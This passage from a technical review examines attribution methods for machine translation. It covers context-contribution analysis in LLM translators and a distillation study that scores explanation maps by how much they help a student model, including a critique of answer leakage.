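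The static patterns of Xu and colleagues offer slightly more, since a method's scores have to reflect changes in which words are important during a translation. But shuffling the source words in the same way in every column would leave the cosines unchanged, and *wir* could still rank first for *accessible*. Success at hallucination detection is good evidence about the balance between source and prefix, but testing the individual highlights still requires removing or replacing particular words.

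### Translation by large language models

Large language models usually have no separate encoder. The instructions, any sample translations, the source sentence and the translation so far form a single text, so when the source's share is low, the rest may come from the instructions or sample translations as well as the prefix.

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI, the method that ALTI+ extends, to models with 7 billion parameters. These included Llama-2, a general model, and Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further on multilingual text that included translated sentences. Each prompt contained five sample translations. The source side of a sample contributed more to the output than its translation did, and earlier samples tended to contribute more than later ones. In the models not trained on translated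 sentences, the first sample contributed most in over 95% of cases.

Some of this preference for early samples could come from the method. Each position in these models can take in information only from earlier positions, so multiplying the shares over many layers tends to shift them towards the beginning. But the method can't explain all of it, because a task description placed before the samples contributed very little. The preference also weakened considerably, especially in Tower, when Zaranis and colleagues replaced the last sample with the test sentence and its translation.

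In one failure, Tower copied the translation of the first sample word for word, and the source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that sample's source side. To test whether a low source share detects such failures, Zaranis and colleagues had a larger language model label the translations that were fully detached from the source. The AUC for Tower was 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian, but for Llama-2 it was only 52.3 from English to Russian, close to chance. The low share mainly detected copied samples, which were common among Tower's failures but not Llama-2's. The results cover only small models from one family, and the labels came from a language model, not from people.

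More recent research often detects hallucinations without looking inside the translation model. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a version of BLASER-QE to find bad translations and trains the model to avoid them. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gives language models two candidate outputs and asks which one contains a hallucination. These methods can help with quality control, but they don't show what the translation model relied on.

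The definition of hallucination has also widened. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) includes output in the wrong language and refusals to translate. A refusal may well depend heavily on one offensive word in the source, and a test for low source share would then miss it. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) examines text that language models add to their translations, and describes ALTI+ as a way to find sentences with minimal source contribution. Suppose a model translates *Berlin* as "Berlin, the capital of Germany". The description is not in the source, but the model added it because of the word *Berlin*, so a faithful attribution method should highlight that word.

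## Training a student model on the highlights: the 2026 distillation study

Hallucination detection mostly tests the total score of the source words, not which of them ranks highest. In 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried to judge the whole attribution map. They computed maps from a trained translation system, the teacher, and fed them to a new system, the student, while it learned to translate. If the student translated better with one method's maps than with another's, they counted the first method's maps as the better explanations.

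### From human guesses to student models

The idea comes from simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps somebody reproduce a model's behaviour. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Hase and Bansal tested this in 2020 by having people predict a classifier's output, first without an explanation and then with one. A better explanation should improve their predictions more. In 2022, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the people with a second model. They used the first model's word scores to guide the second on several classification tasks, and took the change in the second model's performance as evidence of how useful the scores were.

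This is harder to interpret for translation than for classification. A translation student has to produce a whole sentence rather than choose one label, so an explanation of that sentence can reveal part of the answer in many more ways.

The 2026 study has two teachers. Marian-MT, the smaller one, has a separate model for each language pair, and mBART is a large multilingual model. The maps come from Inseq, a Python library that computes attribution scores for models that generate text. The students have the same design as Marian but start untrained, and each learns from 220,000 sentence pairs in German–English, French–English or Arabic–English. In the main test, the procedure is:

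1. Give the teacher a source sentence and its human translation, and compute an attribution map for the pair.
2. Rescale each column of the map to run from 0 to 1.
3. Train the student on the source, the translation and the map.
4. For each test sentence, give the student the source and a map, let it translate, and compare the result with the human translation.

The map in step 4 also comes from step 1, so the teacher computed it from the same translation that the student now has to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and ask readers to treat the BLEU scores as a comparison of methods, not as an ordinary measure of translation quality.

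### How the map enters the student

Before turning its raw attention scores into weights, the student combines each raw score A with the matching map value E in one of four ways:

- Addition: A + E
- Multiplication: A × E
- Averaging: (A + E) / 2
- Replacement: E alone

Multiplication gave the highest BLEU in the main experiments, and averaging almost always gave the lowest. Judging from the formulas, this may be because multiplication lets the student learn how closely to follow the map. Suppose the map gives one of 20 positions a 1 and the rest 0. With replacement, that position gets only 12.5% of the weight, because the exponential of 1 is only 2.7 times that of 0. With multiplication, the student can learn a raw score of 5 for every position, and the same position then gets 89%.

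Multiplying a pair's raw score by a map value of 0 sets the score to 0, which raises it if it was negative. Nourbakhsh and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe multiplication as a gate that suppresses pairs with a map value near 0.

The best results came from putting the map into the encoder's self-attention, where source words attend to one another. This is an odd place for the map, which relates source words to target words. For *und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen*, the encoder's table and the map both have nine German rows, but the table has nine German columns and the map has ten English ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) padded the map with zeros to make it fit, and the 2026 study presumably does the same.

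The student must then treat each English position as the German position with the same number. *Machen* is the ninth German word, and its translation *make* is the fifth English word, so a good map has a high value in row 9, column 5. In the encoder, that cell controls how much *machen* attends to the fifth German word, *material*. *Material* has no bearing on the translation *make*, but its vector also encodes its position in the sentence. Attending to it can therefore add to the vector for *machen* the information that the translation of *machen* comes fifth.

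The number of non-padding columns likewise shows that the translation has ten words, though the systems actually count subwords. The map can therefore reveal both the order and the length of the translation to the student before it has written anything.

### Results for eight methods

The table gives BLEU for German–English with multiplication in the encoder. The student has to reproduce the human translation in the first two columns and Marian's own translation in the last, where the map explains that same translation.

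| Map | Marian maps, human translation | mBART maps, human translation | Marian maps, Marian's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
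| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |

Attention and value zeroing also ranked highest in the other two language pairs, and GradientSHAP ranked lowest. The largest gain was in French–English, where value zeroing maps from mBART raised BLEU from 27.1 to 63.0. A second measure, chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, mostly rose and fell with BLEU.

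The choice of operator can change the ranking considerably. With mBART's maps for German–English, attention came second under multiplication but sixth under addition, where its score of 25.0 was below the score without any map. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the poor results with the other operators to mBART's attention giving its highest values to the last source token in every column. Under multiplication, the student can apparently still use the smaller values. How well a map explains mBART can't depend on the operator, so at least part of the score measures how easily the student can use the map.

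### What the map gives away

One test sentence in the study shows how much a map might reveal. The German is *Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre*, and the human translation, "I thought that would be the end of it", has nine words. These are some of the students' translations, with maps from Marian:

| Map | Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | I thought it was finished. | 9.9 |
| Gradient norm | I thought it would have been finished with it. | 12.6 |
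| Attention | I thought that would have an end to it. | 32.5 |
| Value zeroing | I thought this might be the end of it. | 58.1 |

Without a map, the student produced a short, good translation. With maps from Marian, seven of the eight students produced exactly nine words, and the eighth produced eight. Several reached nine words with a clumsy "with it" at the end, where the human translation has "of it". With GradientSHAP maps from mBART, the student produced "I thought it was the only way it was", which also has nine words but makes little sense.

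This example is a single sentence, so it proves little, but it is what one would expect if the students were getting the length and layout of the human translation from the map. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They describe the maps as an auxiliary "memory" from which the student can reconstruct the target, and give this as one reason for not using a measure that compares meanings.

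Leakage also affects the 2020 proxy test, where a highlight can reveal which word comes next. The problem is worse in the student test because the student gets the columns for all the target words at once. It also gets graded scores, which can carry more information than a list of top words.

A faithful map could do worse than an unfaithful one for this reason. Suppose the teacher translates *mechanic* with a feminine Spanish noun because of *she*. A faithful map would give *she* a high score in that noun's column. A map that gave only *mechanic* a high score would leave out the reason for the gender, but would show the student more clearly which word to translate at that point. The student might well produce a better sentence with the second map.

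### What the random and diagonal maps rule out

To check that the gains weren't accidental, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained students on meaningless maps, using only multiplication. Random maps lowered BLEU by 2.8 points in German–English, 2.1 in French–English and 2.9 in Arabic–English. Maps with high values close to the diagonal, as if the first source word produced the first target word and so on, lowered it by 4.2, 2.9 and 3.3 points respectively.

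These controls show that the students didn't improve merely because they had an extra input, and that the general tendency of translations to follow the order of the source wasn't enough to help them. If the random maps had as many filled columns as the real ones, which the study doesn't specify, knowing the length alone wasn't enough either.

But neither control contains information about where each source word goes in the particular translation, so they can't show whether a map helps because it reflects what the teacher did or because it shows how the two sentences correspond. Testing this requires a map made from the right pair of sentences without the teacher. One could run an alignment program such as fast-align on the source and the human translation and give its links to the student. If those maps worked as well as attention, the result would be little evidence about what the teacher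 did.

### Maps made without a teacher

The 2025 study contains something close to this control, although its purpose was different. Nourbakhsh and colleagues wanted to know what linguistic information the maps contain, so they built other maps from grammar alone. A cell was 1 if the source word and the target word had the same part of speech and 0 otherwise. In the row for *material*, for example, every English noun would get a 1. They gave these maps to students in the same way as attribution maps, in training and at test time. The table gives BLEU:

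| Map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Gradient norm | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Same part of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |

In two of the four language pairs, the grammatical maps beat every attribution method. These maps contain no information about what the teacher computed, because the tags come from separate software. If a better student meant a better explanation, matching nouns with nouns would explain the French–English teacher better than its own attention does. This result, reported by the researchers who proposed the criterion, is the best evidence against it.

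The comparison is not quite fair to the attribution methods, because in 2025 their maps kept only the highest value in each row and set the others to 0, while a grammatical map could have several 1s per row. The graded maps used in 2026 helped much more. Attention raised French–English BLEU by 28.8 points, compared with 11.2 in 2025, so graded attention might well have beaten the grammatical maps. But the two studies prepared their data differently, and a graded map can also reveal more of the translation.

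Only some kinds of linguistic map helped. Maps that matched grammatical roles, such as subject with subject, raised BLEU to 37.67 in French–English and 38.23 in Spanish–Italian but lowered it slightly in the other two pairs. Maps that matched types of name, such as people with people, lowered it in all four pairs, probably because most words aren't names, so most entries in these maps are 0.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also measured how often the maps agreed. Value zeroing shared 57% to 67% of attention's top positions, depending on the language pair, whereas the gradient norm shared only 22% to 25%. The similar results for attention and value zeroing are therefore not independent successes.

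Overlap with grammar explains the results less well. In French–English, the gradient norm covered 25% of the cells with matching parts of speech and value zeroing only 15%, yet value zeroing helped the student far more. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm's other highlights add noise.

### Maps in cross-attention

Using the maps in cross-attention usually made translation worse. Cross-attention already links each target word to the source words, so a map that shows which source words matter for each target word should help most there. In German–English, attention maps from Marian lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 25.6 under multiplication and to 15.7 under replacement. In Arabic–English, replacement with attention maps lowered it from 40.7 to 13.7.

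The ranking changed as well. In French–English with multiplication, integrated gradients scored highest, at 31.7, compared with 27.0 without a map. Attention scored lowest of the eight methods, at 19.9, although it had done best in the encoder.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map's columns stop matching the student's output at test time. In training, the student follows the human translation, so the eighth column always corresponds to the eighth target token. At test time, the student generates its own translation. If it writes "and we would like to make this material accessible", *accessible* is the ninth word, but the map's column for *accessible* is still the eighth. From then on, every column directs the student to source words for a different step.

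This explanation is plausible. One could test it by making the student follow the human translation and measuring the probability it gives each word, so that the columns always match. If attention maps did well in that test, the losses would be due to the mismatch rather than the maps.

When the map is given to the encoder, by contrast, the student receives all of it before it generates the first word, so it can fit the translation to the columns. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that encoder maps work because the encoder makes information about the future translation available to the whole sentence.

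The student can also benefit when the map replaces the encoder's raw attention scores, even though it can then no longer learn for itself which German words should attend to which. With Marian's value zeroing maps, it scored 41.9, which is 16 points more than a student with normal attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that applying the maps to only four of the eight heads made little difference, so a few heads are apparently enough to pass on what the student needs. With attention maps and multiplication, BLEU even rose slightly, from 45.8 to 47.2.

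### Reproducing the teacher's own translation

A human translation is a poor standard for faithfulness because the teacher might never have produced it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's own translation of the source with the help of a map that explains that translation. This is closer to simulatability because the student has to predict what the teacher did, including its mistakes.

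Without a map, the German–English students scored 54.6 in this test, about twice their score on human translations. A system's own translations are probably more regular and so easier to predict. Attention maps raised their score to 75.4. Value zeroing raised the score from 53.4 to 83.0 in French–English and from 59.5 to 82.8 in Arabic–English.

This test is better than the first, but the leak remains because the student still receives, at test time, a map computed from the translation it has to reproduce. A map that shows the layout of the teacher's translation would help even if it highlighted words that the teacher had not used. The methods also ranked much as they did with human translations, as one would expect if both tests mainly measure how clearly a map shows that layout. But faithful methods could also do well in both tests, so the similar ranking isn't conclusive.

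The French–English results are a reason for caution about the ranking of the gradient methods. With multiplication, gradient norm scored 73.4 and gradient × input 62.2, although their scores had been within half a point on human translations. With addition, both scored about the same as a student without a map. The study reports one figure for each combination, not an average over several training runs, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance.

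### A preference for maps that resemble attention

Nourbakhsh and colleagues think some maps help more than others because they more closely resemble something a Transformer can produce. To test this, they trained another Transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce the teacher's map from a source sentence and its translation. For each target word, they compared the three highest-ranked source words in the two maps. If the teacher's map has *verfügbar*, *machen* and *alle* for *accessible*, and the Attributor's has *verfügbar*, *machen* and *material*, the overlap is two thirds.

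Across the eight methods, the average overlap correlated with the students' BLEU scores at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language pair and operator. Agreement on the order of the top three words correlated with BLEU at 0.74 to 0.95. The Attributor's match to the full distribution of scores correlated much more weakly, at 0.27 to 0.56.

Each of these correlations uses only eight points. The rank correlations were also lower, typically between 0.65 and 0.85, which suggests that much of the relationship comes from the wide gap that separates attention and value zeroing from the other methods. Still, the pattern held for all three language pairs.

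If this explanation is right, the most useful maps are the ones whose top words another network can work out from the text alone, so the test doesn't measure faithfulness. Much like a word alignment program, the Attributor has access only to the two sentences, not to the teacher's internal computations. A map that can be reproduced this way can still be faithful, because what the teacher does also depends on those two sentences. But a faithful map of some peculiar habit of the teacher would be hard to reproduce and would probably score badly.

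The design also favours attention more directly. The Attributor produces its map with a cross-attention layer, and the student receives its map inside an attention layer, so a map that already looks like attention should be easier to produce and to use. Value zeroing is related to attention too, since it measures the effect of removing a word inside attention rather than using the attention weights themselves.

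The methods also differ in which layers they use. The attention and value zeroing maps are averages over all layers, while most of the gradient methods use only the first layer. The exception is layer gradient × activation, which is gradient × input at the last encoder layer. Changing only the layer raised German–English BLEU from 33.7 to 37.7 with Marian and from 28.2 to 32.2 with mBART. The study did not test integrated gradients at a later layer, so it is unclear how much of attention's lead over that method, about 10 points with Marian, is due to the choice of layer.

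Finally, the study uses the Euclidean norm to get one score per token, so the gradient scores lose their sign. A word like *nur* could therefore get a high score for *should* in all six gradient methods. This probably explains why gradient × input and gradient norm gave such similar results with human translations.

Averaging, which keeps the sign, gave worse results. But the comparison doesn't show how the signed scores that Ding and colleagues recommended would perform, especially with SmoothGrad, which the study leaves out.

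GradientSHAP may have scored low because it averages over random draws, and too few draws would give a noisy map. Integrated gradients also needs enough points along its path. The study reports neither the number of draws nor the number of points, so some of the gradient maps may be poor approximations of what the methods would give with more computation.

### Taking the answer out of the test

The simplest way to stop the leak would be to use the maps only in training. The student would then translate new sentences without maps, so a map could help only by teaching the student something that carries over to other sentences. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggested research in this direction for a practical reason, because a system that needs a map of the finished translation can't translate anything new.

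A student trained this way would have to learn to translate without the map, perhaps through an extra penalty when its attention differs from the map. Yin and colleagues trained translation systems in a similar way on the clues that translators had marked, then tested the systems without the marks. The gains would surely be much smaller than 20 BLEU points, and telling eight methods apart might take several training runs for each. Even then, a map could help a student learn without being a faithful explanation, since a student would probably also learn something from maps of human word alignments.

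The amount of computation is already a problem. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used 20 graphics processors and left out LIME and ReAGent, which need many runs of the teacher for every sentence. They also left out prediction difference, the best method in the 2020 proxy test, although Li and colleagues had computed it for a million sentence pairs. They name several other gaps, including scores for the target prefix, maps from individual layers, and tasks other than translation. In summarization, for example, output words often don't closely match input words, so a map would probably reveal much less about the order of the output.
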